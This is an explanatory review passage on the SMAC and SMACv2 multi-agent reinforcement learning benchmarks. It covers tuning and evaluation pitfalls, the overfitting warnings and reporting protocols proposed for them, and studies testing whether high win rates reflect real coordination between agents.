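| 3s5z_vs_3s6z | 3 | 93 | 75 |

Most of the improvement remains with general settings. But in the last two scenarios, tuning for the individual battle added 9 and 18 points, so the scores in the third column are higher than QMIX would achieve in a new scenario without further tuning.

Hu and colleagues then tuned rival algorithms in the same way. Several research groups had published variants of QMIX that they reported as improvements, most of which relax its monotonicity constraint. One of these, QPLEX, had beaten QMIX in its own authors' tests but lost to it in another group's. With a common tuning procedure and 10 million training samples each, QMIX averaged 94.9%, ahead of Qatten (92.7%), QPLEX (92.5%) and WQMIX (90.5%). The 94.9% average covers nine SMAC scenarios and one predator-prey task. On the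 SMAC scenarios alone, QMIX averaged 94.3%.

The results undermine the claim that these variants are better at SMAC, but they are weaker evidence that QMIX is the best. Its lead depends heavily on 3s5z_vs_3s6z, where it scored 75% and the three variants scored between 56% and 68%. Without that scenario, QMIX averages 96.8% on SMAC, Qatten 96.5% and even the older VDN 96.4%. Hu and colleagues also used 3s5z_vs_3s6z to choose the settings, and they reported these medians without a measure of spread.

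Equal conditions can also put an algorithm at a disadvantage. LICA, which drops the monotonicity constraint entirely, averaged only 29.2%. It was originally trained on 64 million samples, with a central network of about 29.7 million parameters. Hu and colleagues cut the network to 389,000 parameters to bring its size closer to the others'. Their comparison shows how LICA performs with less computing power, and a researcher with more might reach a different conclusion.

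### Different versions of the game

SMAC runs on StarCraft II, a commercial game that has changed since 2019. In the SMAC repository's instructions, WhiRL warns that performance is not always comparable between versions of the game. The laboratory still offers the data from the 2019 runs, but calls it outdated and tells users not to compare it with results from the current version.

Hu and colleagues give the same warning about their own results. They used version 4.10, while earlier researchers had used 4.6. Researchers who copy QMIX scores from the 2019 table and run their new algorithm on version 4.10 are therefore comparing scores from two different tests. The reanalysis by Gorsane and colleagues avoids this problem because all its runs come from the same set of experiments.

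### Evaluation overfitting

In 2011, eight years before he helped design SMAC, Whiteson warned about benchmarks of this kind in *Protecting Against Evaluation Overfitting in Empirical Reinforcement Learning*, written with Tanner and colleagues. The paper describes evaluation overfitting, in which an algorithm does well in a test but not across the target distribution, the range of conditions that the test is supposed to represent.

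They were most concerned about environment overfitting, in which researchers adapt a learning algorithm too closely to one environment. Their extreme example involves Mountain Car, a standard exercise in which an agent has to get a weak car up a hill. A programmer could write the known best solution into the "learning" algorithm, which would outperform every algorithm that has to learn. Researchers rarely do this on purpose, but a simulator gives them unlimited data, so they can keep adjusting an algorithm until it contains a great deal of knowledge about the test.

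Whiteson and colleagues distinguished overfitting from fitting, which means adapting an algorithm to the target distribution and which they considered always desirable. Whether the tuned QMIX is overfitted therefore depends on the target. If researchers only wanted to win these particular battles, tuning for each one would be fitting. But Samvelyan and colleagues had presented SMAC as a step towards problems such as coordinating self-driving cars and drones. If those problems are the target, widening the network just for 3s5z_vs_3s6z is overfitting, because coordinating cars doesn't require it.

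Gorsane and colleagues applied the warning to SMAC because researchers normally train and test in the same scenario, and had reused the same scenarios until most of the best scores were close to 100%. They asked how far the field had overfitted to the benchmark. High scores alone don't show overfitting, since better algorithms would produce them too. A direct check would be to take algorithms tuned on SMAC and train them on related tasks without further tuning.

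Whiteson and colleagues proposed a way to build such a check into the benchmark. The evaluator defines a set of environments Θ and a probability distribution μ over them, and tests each algorithm on newly drawn environments. In a helicopter task they cite, the wind changes from trial to trial, so an agent has to adapt and its designer can't prepare it for one particular wind. The evaluator can let researchers know the distribution and practise on it freely, or keep it secret. Secrecy protects better against overfitting but requires a trusted third party and is practical mainly for competitions.

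### A standard protocol

Gorsane and colleagues recommended tests of this kind but expected progress on them to take years. They proposed a standard protocol for existing benchmarks in the meantime. The table compares the protocol's defaults with the practices used in the 2019 paper.

| | Samvelyan and colleagues | Gorsane and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Training runs | 5 | 10 |
| Training length | No fixed length | 2 million steps, or 20 million for on-policy algorithms |
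| Regular tests | 32 battles every 10,000 steps | The same |
| Final test | None | 320 battles with the best policies found in training |
| Result in each scenario | Median, 25th to 75th percentile | Mean, 95% confidence interval |
| Result across scenarios | Average of the medians | Interquartile mean, 95% bootstrap interval |

The larger final test reduces the standard error from 5.3 percentage points to 1.7 for a team with a true win rate of 90%. On-policy algorithms such as MAPPO get ten times as many steps because they need more new battles to learn from.

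The interquartile mean is the average of the scores that remain after discarding the lowest and highest quarters. For eight runs with scores of 0, 5, 60, 85, 90, 95, 97 and 100, the ordinary mean is 66.5, the median is 87.5 and the interquartile mean is 82.5. The interquartile mean is less sensitive to a few extreme runs than the ordinary mean, and it uses more of the data than the median does.

The bootstrap then estimates how much this figure depends on chance. Many times over, a computer draws a new set of runs from the existing ones in each scenario, allowing repeats, and recalculates the interquartile mean. The middle 95% of the results form the confidence interval. Because the method pools runs from many scenarios, researchers can get a useful interval without a large number of runs in each.

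Gorsane and colleagues also asked benchmark designers to name a fixed minimum set of scenarios, so that authors could no longer choose their own. They asked authors to compare against the best published algorithm, tune every algorithm with the same computing budget, and release their code, settings and raw data.

Even if everyone followed the protocol, readers would still need raw data to compare studies, because the protocol's normalised scores depend on which algorithms each study includes. To put scenarios on a common scale, the protocol converts an algorithm's total reward G in a scenario to (G − min)/(max − min), where the minimum and maximum come from all the algorithms in the same study. Suppose three algorithms earn 10, 18 and 19. The second one's score is (18 − 10)/(19 − 10) ≈ 0.89. If the researchers leave out the weakest algorithm, the same reward of 18 becomes a score of 0. The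 normalised scores are still useful for comparing algorithms within a study.

The protocol also requires a lot of computing power. Ten runs take twice as much as five, and SMAC was already one of the most computationally demanding environments in the field. Gorsane and colleagues accepted that researchers would sometimes need other defaults, and suggested interpreting every result in light of the computing power used to produce it.

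### Practice since 2022

Several of the same researchers repeated the survey in *How much can change in a year?* (Singh, Mahjoub and colleagues, 2023), which covered 29 papers from April to December 2022. These papers used fewer of SMAC's easy scenarios, which had become trivial, and no longer used COMA, an outdated baseline. But QMIX's scores still varied widely between papers except in easy scenarios, and about a third of the papers still reported no measure of spread. A fifth did not explain how they combined results from different runs. These findings are weak evidence of whether the protocol works, because Gorsane and colleagues published it only in September 2022, too late for most of the papers to follow it.

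Three more recent papers show the remaining difficulties, though they are too few to establish a trend. In *Conditional Diffusion Model for Multi-Agent Dynamic Task Decomposition*, Zhu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) tested CD3T, an algorithm that divides a battle into subtasks, in eight scenarios, one of which, 8m, is not among the 14 in the 2019 paper. They reported the mean and standard deviation of five runs. CD3T did best in almost every scenario, while QMIX did poorly in the super-hard ones. Hu and colleagues had reached at least 93% with a tuned QMIX in all five super-hard scenarios, so CD3T's advantage may partly reflect Zhu and colleagues' settings for QMIX.

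*MARPO* also used five runs. It trained for 10 million steps and averaged the win rate over the last 2 million, instead of taking the best test result. Its main results cover six scenarios from SMAC-Hard, two of which (3m and 3s_vs_4z) are not among the original 14. SMAC-Hard keeps SMAC's scenario names but changes the opponents' tactics. QMIX won 34.9% of its battles in this version of 3s5z, compared with 97% in the original in 2019, so a reader who saw only the scenario name might think one of the figures was wrong. Neither *MARPO* nor the paper by Zhu and colleagues gives its version of StarCraft II in the main text.

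*Multi-agent Coordination via Flow Matching* (Lee, Lee and Zhang, 2026) trains agents on fixed collections of recorded battles, without letting them try out actions during training. Its SMAC results combine 18 such collections from eight scenarios of SMAC and SMACv2. Scores in this setting also depend on how well the recorded teams played, so a lower win rate than QMIX gets from ordinary training does not mean that the paper's algorithm is worse.

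## Does a high SMAC score show that agents have learned to coordinate?

A high SMAC score is only limited evidence that agents have learned to coordinate. A high win rate shows that a team has found actions that beat one scripted enemy from one starting position. In several scenarios, agents can win while ignoring almost everything they see, so they don't have to react to the enemy or to each other. A few of the hardest scenarios require more.

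### Why a rehearsed plan can be enough

Ellis, Samvelyan, Whiteson and colleagues based their criticism of SMAC on the fact that some fixed list of actions is optimal in any deterministic game that always starts in the same state. Each state and joint action in such a game lead to exactly one next state, so a team whose policies involve no chance will fight the same battle every time. An observer could write down the team's joint actions **u**₀, **u**₁, **u**₂, …, and each agent would do just as well by following its part of the list as by watching the battlefield. This is also true of the best possible team.

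An agent that follows such a list has an open-loop policy, which depends only on the time step and the agent's identity. A closed-loop policy also depends on what the agent observes. If open-loop policies are good enough, what an agent can see doesn't matter.

Random events make observations useful, but the agents may still not need each other's information. Ellis and colleagues call partial observability meaningful only if one agent sees something that affects what a teammate should do, and the teammate can neither see nor infer it. For example, a Marine might notice an enemy approaching from a side that its teammate cannot see. An enemy that every agent sees, or that none can discover, doesn't meet this condition. Ellis and colleagues consider the condition essential to the theoretical difficulty of Dec-POMDPs, for which no efficient general algorithm can exist.

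Critics argue that SMAC hides little of the information an agent needs. Agents see further than they can shoot, and the two armies start close together, so an agent can usually find a target by itself.

### Fighting without observations

Ellis and colleagues tested how much the agents rely on observations by training MAPPO and QMIX agents that received only the time step and their own identity. The algorithms still had access to the global state during training.

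Open-loop agents trained with MAPPO did as well as normal ones in 2s3z, 3s5z, 1c3s5z and bane_vs_bane. They did much worse than normal agents in 8m_vs_9m and 27m_vs_30m, but still had high win rates. The researchers then tried open-loop QMIX in the scenarios that open-loop MAPPO had not fully solved. It did well in MMM2 and in 2c_vs_64zg, where open-loop MAPPO had learned nothing. Neither algorithm found a good open-loop policy in 5m_vs_6m, 6h_vs_8z, corridor or 3s5z_vs_3s6z.

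SMAC still gave these agents a list of the actions available at each step, so they were not completely blind. An agent can only attack enemies within range, so the list reveals which enemies are close. An agent that gave a high probability to attacking a certain enemy at every step would tend to fire whenever that enemy came into range. The test may therefore overstate how well a team can do with a truly fixed sequence of actions.

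Agents that each follow a list of actions can still coordinate. If five Marines' lists have them shoot the same enemy at the same step, the Marines are focusing their fire, and the training algorithm had to find lists that fit together. But all of this coordination happens during training, and the agents cannot adjust if a battle goes differently than expected.

A fixed list of actions can also be hard to find. In 2019, independent Q-learners with normal observations lost most of their battles in 3s5z, even though observations turned out to be unnecessary in that scenario. High scores in such scenarios are evidence of progress in searching for joint plans, which is part of the coordination problem.

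### Predicting the team's value from the time step

The second test used QMIX's team value, its estimate of the reward still to come. Ellis and colleagues recorded thousands of battles by trained QMIX teams. They then hid some or all of the features in those recordings and trained a new network to reproduce the team values. With all the features hidden, the network could do little more than count time steps.

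The table gives the typical (root-mean-square) error as a percentage of the average team value.

| Scenario | Everything hidden | Nothing hidden |
|---|---|---|
| 5m_vs_6m | 21 | 14 |
| 6h_vs_8z | 12 | 5.2 |
| 3s5z_vs_3s6z | 8.7 | 4.1 |
| corridor | 7.8 | 3.7 |
| 2c_vs_64zg | 7.2 | 1.8 |
| 8m_vs_9m | 6.1 | 3.6 |
| 27m_vs_30m | 5.1 | 3.6 |

In an eighth scenario, 3s_vs_5z, the error with everything hidden was 3.7%. The time step alone was thus enough to predict the team value to within 10% in six of the eight scenarios. Hiding information about teammates sometimes made almost no difference to the error. In 2c_vs_64zg, where two Colossi (large walking machines) fight 64 Zerglings, hiding everything about the other Colossus left the error at 1.9%. Hiding the enemies' health raised it to 5.5%.

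This is weaker evidence than the open-loop test. The remaining reward falls as a battle goes on, so a team that wins in roughly the same way each time will have predictable values even if its agents watch the battlefield closely. The values of an agent's possible actions may also differ by only a few per cent, which an error of 8% can hide. In corridor, the network predicted the team value to within 7.8%, yet no open-loop policy did well there.

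### Memory and simultaneous decisions

By contrast, the 2019 memory experiment suggests that the current observation is not enough in 3s_vs_5z, where Samvelyan and colleagues found a recurrent network crucial for learning to kite. But an agent can need memory for reasons unrelated to its teammates. For example, SMAC's agents don't observe their own weapon's cooldown, so a Stalker may have to remember when it last fired. This is an inference, because the experiment did not test what the agents remembered.

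SMAC's reward may also make simultaneous decisions easier. *Breakthrough the Suboptimal Stable Point in Value-Factorization-Based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the payoff under SMAC's reward design as nearly monotonic, meaning that if one of an agent's actions is better for the team than another, it usually stays better whatever the agent's teammates do. Agents then seldom have to guess each other's next move. This is consistent with the success of IPPO, which has no central value function. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues also inferred that the hard scenarios lack a common coordination trap.

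### SMACv2

Ellis and colleagues designed SMACv2 so that agents could no longer rely on a rehearsed plan. They made three changes:

- Teams are random. Each scenario belongs to one of StarCraft's three factions and uses three unit types. Two types each have a 45% chance of filling any place in the team, and a special unit, such as the Medivac, has a 10% chance. A team of five can have 21 different compositions. The enemy gets the same units, plus a few extra in asymmetric scenarios.
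- Starting positions are random. The armies either mirror each other across the map, or the learning team starts in the centre with enemies along the four diagonals.
- Units have their true sight and attack ranges from StarCraft II, except that the attack range is never below 2.

The benchmark has 15 scenarios, five for each faction, ranging from 5 units against 5 to 20 against 23. It tests agents on new battles from the same distribution as the training battles, much like the tests Whiteson recommended in 2011. Agents therefore have to handle new battles, but not new kinds of unit or unfamiliar teammates.

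In the first experiments, QMIX and MAPPO trained for 10 million steps and reached roughly even win rates in the symmetric scenarios. Win rates were much lower when the enemy had extra units, particularly when 20 units faced 23. The Zerg scenarios were the hardest. An open-loop version of MAPPO failed to learn a good policy in any scenario, although it still received the list of available actions. In the masking test, hiding everything raised the error by 12 to 18 percentage points in the three scenarios with five units a side, compared with at most 7 in SMAC.

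SMACv2 therefore requires agents to use their own observations, but not necessarily each other's. When Ellis and colleagues removed the random starting positions, MAPPO's win rate rose to nearly 100%. Agents without memory did clearly worse than those with it, but still learned reasonable policies. The researchers concluded that the main difficulty is handling many different battles and that hidden information matters less.

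### Enemies that only one agent can see

Ellis and colleagues added the extended partial observability challenge to make hidden information matter. The first agent to come within sight of an enemy always sees it. The benchmark then randomly decides whether each teammate can see that enemy, with probability p that it can and otherwise no view of the enemy even at close range. If the first agent dies, the next one to come within sight of the enemy always sees it, and the benchmark decides again for the others. The recommended setting is p = 0.

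The learning team has six units against five. It also loses the list of available actions, so an agent that orders an impossible attack does nothing that turn. The agents cannot send messages and can learn about an unseen enemy only from how their teammates behave.

QMIX and MAPPO, two of the strongest algorithms in SMAC, came close to solving several of the tasks when every agent could see every enemy in range (p = 1). When important information was divided among the agents, both algorithms struggled to reach even modest win rates at p = 0 and did little better at p = 0.5.

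Better communication might not close the whole gap. Ellis and colleagues also describe p = 0 as the setting in which only the first agent to see an enemy can target it. If the other agents cannot fire at that enemy, the team cannot focus its fire, however well they communicate. The list of available actions also matters a great deal, because p = 0 and p = 1 gave similar results when the researchers left it in place.

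### How much room is left in SMACv2?

SMACv2 was still far from solved in 2026, at least in the scenarios that recent papers report. *MAGIC* (2026) reports that its algorithm, which is based on agents' causal influence on each other, won 66.5% of battles in the Protoss scenario with five units a side, compared with 47.5% for MAPPO and 36.8% for QMIX.

Papers use different SMACv2 scenarios and settings, so the 66.5% is not an established record. The baselines in *MAGIC* also look weak. Its QMIX baseline won 48.2% of battles in the original corridor scenario, where Hu and colleagues had reached 100% with a tuned version, so better tuning might raise the SMACv2 scores too. However, some randomly drawn battles may be impossible to win, which would put the highest possible score below 100%.

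Other recent results also leave room for improvement. The new algorithm in *Breakthrough the Suboptimal Stable Point* earned slightly more reward than QMIX in SMACv2 but won about as often. *MASTARS* (2026) used QMIX to collect recorded battles for training other agents, and QMIX did not reach near-perfect win rates in any of the SMACv2 collections. Several papers test only the smallest battles. *LLM-Guided Communication for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026), for instance, uses the three scenarios with five units a side, so it does not measure performance in larger battles such as 20 units against 23.

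### Do the agents respond to each other?

Agents can score well in a task about predicting their teammates without learning to interpret their behaviour. *Remembering the Markov Property in Cooperative MARL* (Tessera, Hinckeldey et al., 2025) shows this with a simple game. Each of four agents sees its two neighbours' previous actions, chooses an action and predicts what the others will do. The agents share a reward for correct predictions.

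Agents with memory scored 9.97 after training together, but agents that received no observations also scored about 9, because the team had settled on fixed, predictable habits. Replacing two members of the trained team with agents that followed fixed cycles of actions lowered the score from 9.97 to 4.80. New agents with memory could learn to predict these partners if they trained with them from the start. The algorithm could therefore learn to predict its partners, but the original task had not required it. The game is much simpler than SMAC, so the size of the drop does not apply to SMAC.

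In *Probing Dec-POMDP Reasoning in Cooperative MARL*, Tessera, Hinckeldey and colleagues (2026) then trained IPPO and MAPPO agents on 37 scenarios from several benchmarks. They trained each agent with and without memory, ten times each way. Memory gave a statistically significant advantage in only 16 scenarios (43%).

The 16 included all 12 scenarios from SMAX, the fast re-creation of SMAC's battles. The table gives how many SMAX scenarios met each of the study's criteria.

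| Criterion | SMAC-style (of 9) | SMACv2-style (of 3) |
|---|---|---|
| Memory improves the result | 9 | 3 |
| One agent's information helps predict another's action | 6 | 2 |
| Agents' simultaneous actions depend on each other | 4 | 0 |
| One agent's past helps predict another's later action | 6 | 2 |

SMAX thus did much better on memory than the overall figure suggests. But SMAX is not SMAC itself, so the results may not transfer. In SMAX, memory helped even in 3s5z, where QMIX had not needed it in 2019, and the median gain in reward was larger there (1.17) than in 3s_vs_5z (0.23). The 2026 study also used different algorithms, and its agents did not share network parameters.

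The second criterion is the closest to meaningful partial observability. For agents i and j, it uses the conditional mutual information

I(τⁱ, Oⁱ; Aʲ | τʲ, Oʲ)

where τ is an agent's past, O its current observation and A its action. This measures how much agent i's information improves a prediction of j's action for someone who already knows everything j knows. Tessera and colleagues found such a link in two thirds of the scenarios in both groups, and suggest that the redesign may not have increased the flow of information between agents as intended. But SMACv2's basic changes mainly add randomness, and Ellis and colleagues put the hidden enemies in a separate challenge.

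The measure also has a problem. Under decentralised execution, agent j chooses its action using only its own history and current observation. If both are known exactly, agent i provides no further information about that action, so the true value should be zero for every team. The positive results must come from approximating each agent's history and estimating the measure from limited data, so they are much weaker evidence than the memory comparison.

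The third and fourth criteria don't have this problem, because they leave out part of what j knows. Their results suggest that agents in these battles respond to each other over time more often than they make linked decisions at the same moment. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues had suggested something similar about SMAC. However, these criteria detect statistical links in what the agents learned, and such links don't prove that the task requires coordination.

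### The scripted enemy

SMACv2 still uses SMAC's scripted enemy, which is another weakness because agents that always face the same script can learn to exploit its flaws. Ellis and colleagues noticed that the enemy tends to chase units aggressively, so the learning team can lure it out of position. The decoy tactic that agents trained with MA-Trace learned in the corridor map may be another example. A team that wins this way may do badly against an opponent that can't be lured away so easily.

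In *StarCraft+*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) responded with the StarCraft II Battle Arena (SC2BA), in which learning algorithms control both armies. In one mode, two algorithms train against each other. In the other, an algorithm faces an opponent drawn at random for each battle from several trained teams. The reward also penalises a team for its own losses and for running out of time, which discourages teams from avoiding a fight.

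Li and colleagues trained eight algorithms against one another in pairs for 10 million steps in seven symmetric scenarios. Win rates fluctuated as each side adapted to the other, and no algorithm led in every scenario. For most of training, DOP, which trains policies directly, led in four scenarios and QMIX led in two. Their averages were close by the end, although DOP kept a large lead in some of the harder scenarios.

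Opponents that learn make it harder to win with one memorised plan, but they also make scores harder to interpret. If both teams improve equally, their win rates stay the same. A team can also win because its opponent is badly coordinated. Researchers therefore still need a common set of opponents to measure progress.

SMAC-Hard takes the simpler approach of varying the tactics of scripted opponents. QMIX won much less often there than in the original 3s5z scenario, which suggests that a predictable enemy makes winning easier, though the two experiments also differed in other ways. MARL-BattleGrounds (October 2026) uses tournaments instead. HLSMAC is meant to test high-level strategy, which SMAC leaves out.
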